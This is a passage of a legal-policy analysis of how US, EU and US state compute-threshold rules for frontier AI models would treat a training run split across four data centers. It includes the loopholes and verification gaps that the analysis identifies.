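| Link speed | over 100 Gbit/s | over 300 Gbit/s |
| Capacity | "of" 10²⁰ operations per second | greater than 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Sparsity | not mentioned | excluded |
| Multiply-accumulate step | not mentioned | two operations |
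| Number format | not specified | not specified |

The new wording omitted the co-location requirement. The Federal Register notice lists the wording among its "updated collection parameters" and gives no reason for the change. Under it, the four sites would have counted as one set of machines if links faster than 300 Gbit/s connected them. Their combined capacity would have been 1.19×10²⁰ operations per second, and their owner would have had to report. Synchronous training of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 800 Gbit/s between sites, so a developer training that way could not have avoided the definition by spreading the chips over four states.

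The notice's two versions of the definition differ slightly. The explanatory part refers to "networking" of over 300 Gbit/s, while the rule's text refers to "data center networking". An owner could argue that a long-distance fiber line is not data center networking, so the sites remain separate. The bureau could answer that it had deleted the requirement of a single data center, and that the deletion would achieve little if links between data centers did not count. The bureau's answer seems stronger, but a court would start from the rule's text, which the bureau could easily have drafted more clearly.

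Even on the bureau's reading, a developer could avoid reporting by having its sites communicate somewhat less often. If the sites in the earlier example spread each exchange over three steps, the traffic falls from 800 to about 267 Gbit/s, which a 300 Gbit/s link can carry. Under the order's figure of 100 Gbit/s, they would have needed eight steps. Low-communication training needs far less bandwidth than either figure, so neither would be much of an obstacle. Dropping the co-location words had widened the rule's coverage, but raising the link speed partly offset this.

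The wider definition could also have covered too much. Microsoft's links between its AI data centers are far faster than 300 Gbit/s, and because of the word "transitively", a chain of such links could have made a company's sites across the country count as one cluster. The company would have had to report them together even if it never split a training run across sites. This might not have mattered much in practice, because few companies own that many chips.

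It is less clear how the reporting duty would apply if the four sites had four different owners. The duty fell on a person "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of a cluster, and each owner would possess only a quarter of it. The developer would use the whole cluster, but it is debatable whether renting chips counts as possessing them.

Excluding sparsity settled half of the number-format problem, leaving the limit between about 50,500 and 101,000 H100s, depending on whether the bureau used 8-bit or 16-bit speeds. A single site of the reference run could no longer qualify by itself on any of the figures in NVIDIA's table. Counting a multiply-accumulate step as two operations ruled out the argument that it was only one, which would have halved the measured size of every cluster and training run.

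The proposed rule's model-based threshold covered "any AI model training run" above 10²⁶ operations, whereas the order had covered any model trained with more than that amount. The new wording still covers a run split across sites, but it is less clear whether it covers training split over time. A developer might train a model with 0.6×10²⁶ operations, stop, and later continue with another 0.6×10²⁶. The model would clearly exceed the order's threshold, but under the proposed rule the developer could claim two separate runs, each below the threshold. The bureau could reply that the rule defined a training run as "any process" by which a model learns, and that both stages belonged to one process.

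The proposal also left out the lower limit for biological models, which the bureau intended to cover in a separate survey. It applied only to US persons, including companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, so an American developer could not have avoided reporting by placing two of its four sites abroad. A foreign company renting chips in the United States would generally not have had to report its model, so the government would have depended on cloud providers to report it. Under the order's interim cloud test, providers would not have had to report a split run. A foreign developer using American cloud services would have gained the most from splitting a run.

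The bureau invited comments on its new technical parameters, including the cluster definition. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for*, Chaudhry (2024) responded on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with large-scale risks from AI, and proposed a chip registry to track large collections of computing hardware. Such a registry could show that one company held 30,000 chips at each of four sites, whatever the speed of the links between them, but not whether the company had trained one model on all of them. Chaudhry also asked for a confidential channel through which employees of AI companies could pass information to the government. Employees may well know that their company is training one model across four sites.

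The order and the proposal would treat the reference run as follows, assuming 16-bit speeds without sparsity, a US developer that owns all four sites and, for the cloud test only, a foreign customer of US providers.

| Trigger | Synchronous training, 800 Gbit/s links | Low-communication training, 10 Gbit/s links |
|---|---|---|
| Order, model clause | applies | applies |
| Order, cluster clause | does not apply | does not apply |
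| Order, cloud test | does not apply | does not apply |
| Proposal, training run | applies | applies |
| Proposal, cluster | applies if links between sites count as "data center networking" | does not apply |

### Revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. Executive Order 14179 then called for a review of everything agencies had done under 14110. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new administration's AI policy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the fate of both proposed rules as uncertain.

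Hyperdimensional predicted that the Commerce Department would finalize the cloud rule and that it would "almost certainly" become public policy. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy of the document from March 2025. As of December 2026, none of the order's three triggers requires anyone to report.

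The proposals also had legal bases outside the revoked order. The customer checks for cloud providers relied in part on an executive order from January 2021, and the quarterly reports relied on the Defense Production Act, which a president cannot repeal. A later administration could use that act to demand similar reports if Congress keeps the relevant powers in force. The new administration would have to decide again whether to count machines in different data centers together.

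## The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, has a model-based threshold for the most capable AI models and no facility-based one. The threshold covers the reference run wherever the developer places the chips. It is less clear which computation belongs to which model when a developer merges models that it trained separately, trains one model on another's outputs, or shares the work with other companies.

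The relevant rules cover "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The provider of such a model, usually the company that developed it, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model presents "systemic risk", meaning roughly that it is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, the provider must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack.

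In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains how it interprets these rules. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP

Under the EU AI Act, a model presents systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the revoked US order and several US state laws. The Commission usually treats a model as general-purpose at a much lower threshold,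 10²³ FLOP, if it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology. There was already a case for raising it at the end of 2024, when, according to Pistillo and Villalobos's *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, around 20 models were above 10²⁵ FLOP and none was known to be above 10²⁶. Even so, the Commission's text of the Act, which includes all changes up to July 27, 2026, still has 10²⁵. A set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus took effect that day, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for general-purpose models continue as planned. There appears to have been no later amendment to the threshold as of December 2026.

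The word "cumulative" gets its meaning from a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law without creating duties itself. The European Commission's text of *Recital 111* adds up the computation for all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, and names pre-training, the generation of synthetic data (training data that an AI model produces) and fine-tuning. The guidelines turn this into a general rule that a provider should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Besides the training itself, this includes:

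- generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer threw away;
- training any existing models whose parameters the developer merged into the new one or used as its starting point.

A provider may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- testing the model, for example by red-teaming;
- experiments that helped only because people learned from them;
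- training a "parent" model whose knowledge the developer transfers to the new one by distillation;
- training helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- repeating calculations to save memory.

Neither list refers to sites, networks or owners.

### Notification and rebuttal

*Article 52* gives a provider at most two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. Because developers plan large runs and reserve chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. The developer of the reference run would know from its plan that the total will be about ten times the threshold, so the two weeks would start then. At 40% utilization, the four sites together would pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold after about 2.4 days of training, and a single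 site would take just under ten days.

In its notification, the provider must state the total to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold does not have to notify, but the Commission expects it to keep monitoring the total.

A provider can argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It has to show that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests, for instance with benchmark results or forecasts. Safeguards do not count as evidence that the model lacks systemic risk, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage that risk.

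A developer could make such an argument for a split run whose total is close to the threshold. If low-communication training over four sites needs about 1.3 times as much computation as training on a single cluster, a model trained that way with 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP is only as good as one trained on a single cluster with about 0.85×10²⁵. The developer would still have to notify the Commission, but it could cite the difference as a reason to exempt the model. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time, so this argument should become easier to make as leading models improve. It would be much weaker for the reference run, which would still be equivalent to a single-cluster run of about 0.8×10²⁶ FLOP.

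A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk anyway. It can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, based on criteria such as the size of the training dataset, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A developer that kept its total training compute below the threshold would therefore avoid the presumption of systemic risk but could still be subject to the duties.

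### Two ways to estimate the total

The guidelines describe two methods. A provider may use either, or another of its own, if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

*N* is the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the peak speed of each chip and *U* the utilization. For one site of the reference run this gives

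30,000 × 2.16×10⁶ s × 989×10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 2.56×10²⁵ FLOP.

The developer repeats the calculation for the other three sites and adds the results. The table compares the even division of the chips with a very uneven one.

| Site | Chips, even division | Computation (10²⁵ FLOP) | Chips, uneven division | Computation (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 2.563 | 60,000 | 5.127 |
| B | 30,000 | 2.563 | 30,000 | 2.563 |
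| C | 30,000 | 2.563 | 20,000 | 1.709 |
| D | 30,000 | 2.563 | 10,000 | 0.854 |
| Total | 120,000 | 10.25 | 120,000 | 10.25 |

In the uneven case, site D alone stays below 10²⁵ FLOP, but this makes no difference because its computation counts toward the same total. Moving 1,000 chips from one site to another moves their computation from one row to the other and leaves the total unchanged.

That assumes utilization is the same at every site. If it isn't, the developer has to weight each site's utilization by its number of chips. Suppose one site has 60,000 chips running at 45%, and three sites have 20,000 each running at 30%. A plain average is about 34%, which gives 0.87×10²⁶ FLOP. The correct, weighted average is 37.5%, which gives 0.96×10²⁶. The error of about 10% is within the Commission's margin, but a developer near the threshold would still need to avoid it.

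The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the number format matters little here, as under the US order's model clause. A developer that uses the 8-bit peak speed for *H* must also measure utilization against that peak, so the total stays the same.

The architecture-based method does not involve the chips at all. For many language models the guidelines accept the usual shortcut

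C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. If the reference run trains a model of one trillion parameters on 17.1 trillion tokens, the result is 6 × 10¹² × 17.1×10¹² ≈ 1.03×10²⁶ FLOP. Each of the four equal sites processes about 4.3 trillion of those tokens. The formula is meant for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Developers of other designs have to work out the number of operations per token separately.

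The 30% margin matters only near the threshold. A provider that estimates 0.8×10²⁵ FLOP in good faith could have used 1.04×10²⁵, in which case it should have notified the Commission. For the reference run, the true total could be between about 0.7×10²⁶ and 1.3×10²⁶, and even the lower figure is seven times the threshold.

### Why the location of the chips does not matter

The Act's duties apply to whoever places a model on the EU market under its own name. A company does this when it first supplies the model commercially in the EU, whether paid or free, for example as a download, through a cloud service or inside a chatbot. The duties apply wherever the company is based, although one outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there.

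The developer would therefore have the same duties once it sold the model in Europe, whether the four sites of the reference run were all in the United States or in four different countries. Training inside the EU does not trigger these duties if the developer never places the model on the market there. The US reporting rule proposed in 2024, by contrast, applied only to US persons.

The way to avoid the Act is therefore to stay off the European market, which is as easy for a developer with one site as with four. The developer must clearly exclude the EU, or it may still count as the provider when another company builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe. If it does exclude the EU, the other company becomes the provider. The rules are less clear for a model used only inside the developer's own company. The Commission regards this as placing the model on the market if the internal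 use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model used purely for the developer's own research may fall outside the Act.

Splitting a run can even add to the developer's security work. Providers of models with systemic risk must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, and this duty applies during training because the Commission considers the model's life to begin with the main training run. Each of the four sites in the reference run holds a complete copy of the parameters, and a thief needs only one copy, so the developer has to secure four sites instead of one.

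### Parts trained separately and merged

A developer that wanted to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP might claim that it had trained several small models. It could train a separate model at each of 11 sites, with about 10,900 chips per site, and average the models' parameters at the end. Each site would perform 0.93×10²⁵ FLOP in 25 days.

Before the guidelines came out, Harned wrote that merging might pose a difficulty for any rule based on training compute. The guidelines resolve this by requiring the provider to count the compute used to train all the merged parameters. Counted this way, the 11 parts still total 1.03×10²⁶ FLOP. The same reasoning covers low-communication training, which also combines separately trained copies. The four sites of the reference run would combine their copies 1,080 times if they exchanged results every 100 steps.

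The guidelines do not explain how to count compute when merged models share a base model. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 0.4×10²⁵ FLOP, makes three copies, trains each with another 0.15×10²⁵ and merges them. Counting the base once gives 0.85×10²⁵, which is under the threshold, while counting it once for each copy gives 1.65×10²⁵, which is over. The developer trained the base only once, so the lower figure is surely right, but a cautious provider would want the Commission to confirm it.

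How the Act applies is less clear if the developer never merges the parameters. Harned describes a "mixture of agents" built from six openly available models, in which models receive one another's answers along with the user's question. The combination beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on one benchmark. A company could train 11 models separately, combine them in the same way, and sell access to them through a single chat window.

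The Commission could argue that the 11 models function as one and that the computation for all of them contributes to that single model's capabilities. The company could answer that it sells an AI system containing 11 models, each below the threshold, and that the Act distinguishes models from the systems built with them. Under the present wording, the company probably has the better case. However, the combination is not a full substitute for the reference run, because its parts never learn from one another's training data. If it were still as capable as the most advanced models, the Commission would have good reason to consider a designation, but it would first have to decide exactly what to designate.

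### A model trained on another model's outputs

Distillation uses a strong "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", which can come close to the teacher's abilities with a fraction of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos pointed out that the AI Act did not make clear how to treat a student whose teacher was below the threshold. They recommended that regulators allow for compute savings of up to about ten times when calculating the training compute of models made by reusing others. A student trained with 0.6×10²⁵ FLOP could then count as having used up to 6×10²⁵ FLOP.

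The Commission chose a narrower rule, under which a provider counts the computation a teacher model uses to produce private training data, but not the computation used to train the teacher. How much this restricts a developer depends on the amount of data the teacher produces. For example, training a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens requires 0.6×10²⁵ FLOP, which leaves 0.4×10²⁵ FLOP for the teacher before the student reaches the threshold. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a teacher with one trillion parameters could produce about 2 trillion tokens within that limit. Discarded samples count too, so a developer that kept only one sample in ten would have about 200 billion usable tokens.

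A developer can avoid even this limit by making the synthetic data publicly accessible, since the compute used to generate it then no longer counts toward the total. The Commission excludes this compute because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. That is sensible for a company that finds the data on the internet, but less convincing for the company that generated it and knows exactly how much compute that took.

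These rules give a developer with many sites a reason to prefer distillation to merging. If it merges the 11 separately trained models, the merged model's training compute is 1.03×10²⁶ FLOP. If it uses all 11 as teachers for a new student, their training compute is not counted, and the student may stay below 10²⁵ FLOP. The student would be worse than the merged model, since each teacher had under a tenth of the total compute and a student is seldom much more capable than its teachers. But of all the ways to divide a large run into parts whose compute is not added together, distillation has the clearest support in the Commission's text.

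Harned raises a related possibility, in which a company trains a teacher above the threshold, keeps it off the European market and sells only the student there. The guidelines allow a company to avoid the presumption this way. Harned correctly adds that the student could still qualify through its measured capabilities. But until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, only the computation thresholds oblige a provider to notify it, so the Commission would have to identify the student on its own initiative.

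### Later training by the same company or another

Pistillo and Villalobos's simplest example is a developer that trains a model to just below a threshold and then fine-tunes it heavily. They found it unclear whether the US order counted the fine-tuning. They suggested counting it once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, roughly the level at which they saw a measurable gain in performance.

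In the EU, a developer must count all of its own fine-tuning toward the threshold. Under the guidelines, any changes the provider makes after the main training run, or that others make on its behalf, count as part of the same model, even after release. A developer that trains a model with 0.6×10²⁵ FLOP, sells it for a year and then adds another 0.6×10²⁵ has therefore passed the threshold. The developer might object that Recital 111 refers only to computation before deployment, and a court could agree. The Commission evidently disagrees, since it expects providers to track the total throughout the model's life.

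The Commission uses a different test when an independent company changes someone else's model. The company becomes a provider only if the change is significant, and the usual sign is that the change used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model from the reference run, a third is about 3.4×10²⁵ FLOP. Another company could add 3×10²⁵ FLOP, three times the amount that creates the presumption for a new model, and have no duties as a provider.

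The limit is far lower if the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took. For a model with systemic risk, the limit in that case is a third of the threshold, or about 0.33×10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer of the reference run published the total computation used, the limit would rise tenfold for everyone who modifies the model.

The one-third test also leaves a gap just above the threshold. If company A trains a model with 0.9×10²⁵ FLOP and an independent company B adds 0.25×10²⁵, the finished model has taken 1.15×10²⁵ FLOP in total. A is not responsible for what B did, and B used only 28% of the original amount, so under the one-third test neither has to notify the Commission. Under a 15% rule like the one Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for the United States, B's work would count. The Commission calls its test indicative and could decide that B changed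 the model significantly. It could also find that B was working for A, in which case all the computation would count toward A's model. Control over the parameters is an important factor in that decision.

### Several companies in one run

Four different companies might own the four sites of the reference run. If one developer rents all the sites, it is the provider and counts the compute used at all of them, while the chip owners have no duties under these rules. If the four companies train the model together, under the guidelines the coordinator is usually the provider, though the group as a whole might be. The total compute is the same in both cases.

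The Commission leaves the details to case-by-case assessment, and some cases will be hard to decide. If four equal partners each released the finished model under their own name, each would seem to fit the Act's definition of a provider. Decentralized projects are even harder. Covenant-72B was trained with about 4.8×10²³ FLOP, which is above the 10²³ FLOP threshold usually used to identify a general-purpose model. If it were placed on the EU market, someone would have to provide at least a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. These duties would probably fall on whoever organized the run and published the model, rather than on contributors who joined for a few days.

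A coordinator can calculate the total from the size of the model and the number of tokens, without knowing what chips the contributors had.

### Savings that the total does not capture

Pistillo and Villalobos describe two further techniques for reaching a given level of capability with less training compute. One is model expansion, in which the developer trains a small model and then enlarges it. They estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the computation. The guidelines partly address this by requiring the provider to include the computation spent on the small model. Pistillo and Villalobos also recommended adding back the savings, but the guidelines do not do so. If the small and enlarged models together took 0.8×10²⁵ FLOP, the provider counts 0.8×10²⁵, even if training the large model from scratch would have taken twice as much.

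The other technique is to use more computation when people run the model, for example by letting it produce many attempts at an answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation at this stage than is most efficient can make up for about 100 times less training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶. They wanted regulators to take this into account, but the Commission's total covers only training. Both techniques weaken the threshold, but they work just as well in one building as in four, so they give a split run no particular advantage.

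### What the Commission can demand

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models, requiring changes and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A Commission spokesman said in September 2026 that it could also recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

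Providers must already keep a record of training compute. *Annex XI* (2024), the Act's list of technical documentation, includes the computational resources used (such as the number of floating-point operations), the training time, the number of data points and the energy consumed. It does not specifically mention the number or location of training sites. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can demand this documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and a provider that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine.

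For a split run, the Commission could ask for the number of chips at each site, the hours they ran and their measured utilization, then compare the total compute with 6 × P × D. If the developer of the reference run left out three of its four sites, the hardware method would give 0.26×10²⁶ FLOP, while 6 × P × D with 17.1 trillion tokens would still give 1.03×10²⁶. To hide the omission, the developer would also have to falsify the amount of data. The energy figure could serve as a third check, but Annex XI allows a provider that does not know its energy consumption to estimate it from the computational resources used. That estimate would repeat any error in the compute figure.

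All these numbers come from the provider. Article 91 does not cover the companies that rent out the chips, whose records would be the best independent evidence. If the provider's answers are insufficient, the European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows an evaluation of the model, with access through an online interface or other technical means, including source code. This access can show what the model can do, and perhaps how the developer set up the training, but it does not directly show how many operations the training took. Neither article mentions visits to data centers.

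The Commission may not always need the exact compute figure. Once a model is on the market, the Commission can test its abilities and designate it on that basis, whatever total the developer claims. The Commission has less information during training, when only the developer's notification would normally reveal that the model exists.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety and security, including outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk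 received extra questions about their special duties. Mätzler also reports that the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, has opened a channel for whistleblowers. An employee could use it to report that a developer had left a site out of its compute total.

The Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report from October 11. None of these accounts mentions training compute, and as of December 2026 there is no public sign that the Commission has checked any developer's figure.

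## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the most advanced AI models, using the 10²⁶-operation threshold from the revoked federal order. The laws impose duties on a model's developer, not on the companies that own the chips. A developer therefore can't avoid them by splitting a training run among several buildings, although splitting it among several companies might work, at least in California.

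California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, which contained both a model-based rule and a facility-based one. The governor vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024), so neither rule took effect.

### The cluster rule in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a computing cluster as a set of machines connected, directly or through other machines, by data center links faster than 100 Gbit/s. The set must have a peak capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second and be usable for training AI. This definition nearly matches the federal order's but doesn't require the machines to be in a single data center. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, shortly before the Commerce Department proposed a federal definition that also omitted this requirement.

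Under the bill, as under the later federal proposal, the four sites of the reference run would have formed one cluster if their links were fast enough and fiber between cities counted as "data center networking". With 10 Gbit/s links, each site would have counted separately. Like the federal order, the bill did not specify the number format or sparsity, so even a single site might have qualified.

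The operator of a cluster would have had duties whenever a customer used enough computing resources to train a "covered model", one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The operator had to:

- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, with the date and time of each access;
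- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down the customer's training promptly.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called these "know your customer" requirements, a term borrowed from banking. They would have provided evidence independent of the developer. If a developer rented four sites but admitted to only three, the Attorney General could have requested the operators' files and found the same customer paying for all four during the same 25 days. Matching internet addresses might have connected accounts under different names. These records would not have proved that the sites trained one model, but the Attorney General would have known which customer to question.

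The rule would have worked much less well if the customer had rented each site from a different company, because none of the four companies would have operated a cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP/s by itself. The bill's definition of a "person" included a "group of persons acting in concert", but companies are not acting in concert just because they share a customer.

Even an operator with a large enough cluster could have argued that it had no duties toward this customer, because one site supplies only 0.26×10²⁶ operations in 25 days, which is not enough to train a covered model. The Attorney General could have answered that 30,000 chips are enough if they run for 98 days. A developer that owned all four sites would have had no operator checking it, because operators had duties only toward customers.

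The penalty for operators was also small, at most $50,000 for a first violation. Renting out one site for 25 days, or 18 million chip-hours, would bring in $36 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

The cost condition could have excluded the reference run. The run takes 72 million chip-hours, so it costs more than $100 million only if an H100 rents for more than about $1.39 an hour. At the optimistic prices behind Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, its model would not have been a covered model. The three laws that states later enacted have no cost condition.

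### SB 53, the California law in force

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter predecessor of SB 53. SB 53 places no duties on cluster operators, and the only cluster it deals with is CalCompute, a public facility the state may build for researchers.

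*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Under the proposed federal rule, a developer might have claimed that two stages of 0.6×10²⁶ operations each were separate runs, but California's law clearly counts them together as 1.2×10²⁶ operations.

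Later training at a different site can also bring a model over the threshold. Suppose the reference run reaches only 33% utilization and ends at 0.85×10²⁶ operations. If the developer then uses 0.2×10²⁶ for reinforcement learning at a fifth site, the total rises to 1.05×10²⁶ and the law applies. The definition does not mention computation used to generate synthetic data, some of which counts in the EU, so a developer could argue for leaving it out.

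A developer's duties depend on its revenue. Any "frontier developer" must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send summaries to the state of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

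The bill originally set the revenue limit at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reports that the bill's sponsors raised the limit and dropped the audits to address opposition. A new company could pay for the reference run with investors' money while its own revenue stayed below the higher limit. It would then have only the lighter duties and face none of the act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which apply only to large developers.

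The act does not require developers to tell the state how much computation a model took. The transparency report must include items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not the training compute or the sites. Developers therefore decide for themselves whether they are above the threshold. An employee responsible for managing the most serious risks could report a violation, and the act prohibits retaliation for doing so.

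By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the act's definitions. In doing so, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments aligned the act with California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

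Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. As of December 2026, the New York and Illinois acts are law but not yet in effect.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
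| Frontier model | over 10²⁶ operations | over 10²⁶ operations | over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developer's later training | counts | counts | counts |
| Large developer, with affiliates | revenue over $500 million | revenue over $500 million | revenue over $500 million |
| Duties for cluster operators | none | none | none |
| "Person" | not defined | includes a group acting in concert | includes a group acting in concert |
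| Independent audits | none | none | every year |

New York's act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes as a difference from California's. If one of the four sites were in New York, part of the model's development would presumably happen there, and the act would cover the model even if nobody in the state could use it. Splitting a run across states can therefore bring a model under more state laws. This makes little difference for a model sold nationwide, and for that reason Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) predicts that the three acts will work as a de facto national standard.

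New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, main address, offices in the state and major owners, which for a privately held company include everyone with a stake of 5% or more. It does not cover data centers or total training computation, but New York's act lets the supervising office consider additional reporting requirements. The office could ask for each model's total computation and training sites without a new law.

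### What an Illinois auditor could check

From 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a significant step beyond California's and New York's laws. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the audit's result.

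The audit covers the act's section on frameworks and transparency reports, and the act does not explicitly require the auditor to calculate training compute. But an auditor can hardly confirm that a developer published a report for every frontier model without knowing which of its models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, which should include chip counts, running times, token counts and cloud computing bills.

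Suppose a developer that already has one frontier model leaves out a site when it adds up the training compute for its next model. With three sites instead of four, the reference run totals 0.77×10²⁶ operations, which is below the threshold, so the developer publishes no report for it. The auditor could discover the omission by calculating the total from the model's parameter and token counts, or by finding payments for a fourth site. The developer might object that records on a model below the threshold are not reasonably necessary, but the auditor needs them to establish that the model is below it.

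An audit is less likely to uncover a developer's first frontier model. A company that understates the training compute of its only large model does not appear to be a frontier developer, so it would not hire an auditor. The act also places no duties on chip owners, so an auditor depends on the developer for the cloud companies' records.

The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed. The developer must publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and security, so outsiders may be able to see whether the auditor checked compute.

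### Four buildings or four companies

If one company trains the reference run's model across four sites, it uses 1.03×10²⁶ operations in total and is a frontier developer under California law. It is also a frontier developer under New York or Illinois law if the model has the necessary connection to that state. This is true whether the company owns the chips or rents them from four cloud providers, because it uses the computing power either way.

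The answer is less certain if four companies each run one site and train the model together. The result is still a frontier model. But in California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who trains such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold. Each of the four companies could argue that it used only 0.26×10²⁶ operations.

This argument mostly fails in New York because the state's definition of a person includes joint ventures and groups acting in concert. The four companies together can therefore count as one person that used the full amount of compute. Illinois defines a person the same way, and its definition of a frontier developer depends less on how much each person used.

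SB 53 does not define "person", whereas SB 1047's definition included groups acting in concert. California's Attorney General could still argue that the partners had formed a joint venture, or that each partner used all the computation that went into the shared model. SB 53's instruction that courts interpret it liberally would help, but the case would be harder to make than in New York.

The affiliate rules only partly solve the problem. In all three states, the large-developer test adds up the revenues of affiliates, which are companies that control one another or are under common control. If a parent company divided the run among four subsidiaries with revenues of $200 million each, the combined figure would be at least $800 million. Each subsidiary would therefore count as a large frontier developer, but only if it qualified as a frontier developer.

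The rules do not combine the affiliates' computation. New York and Illinois can treat the subsidiaries as a group acting in concert. California would probably have to show that the parent initiated the training and used the computing power through its subsidiaries. The state should be able to show this if the parent planned the run, but it would not need to if the affiliate rule also covered computation.

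Four independent companies with $200 million in revenue each are not affiliates, so the affiliate rule does not combine their revenues. New York or Illinois could treat them as one frontier developer, but it is unclear whether the group would have revenues of $800 million or none of its own. If the revenues do not count together, the group would not be subject to the framework requirement, the Illinois audit or the main civil penalties.

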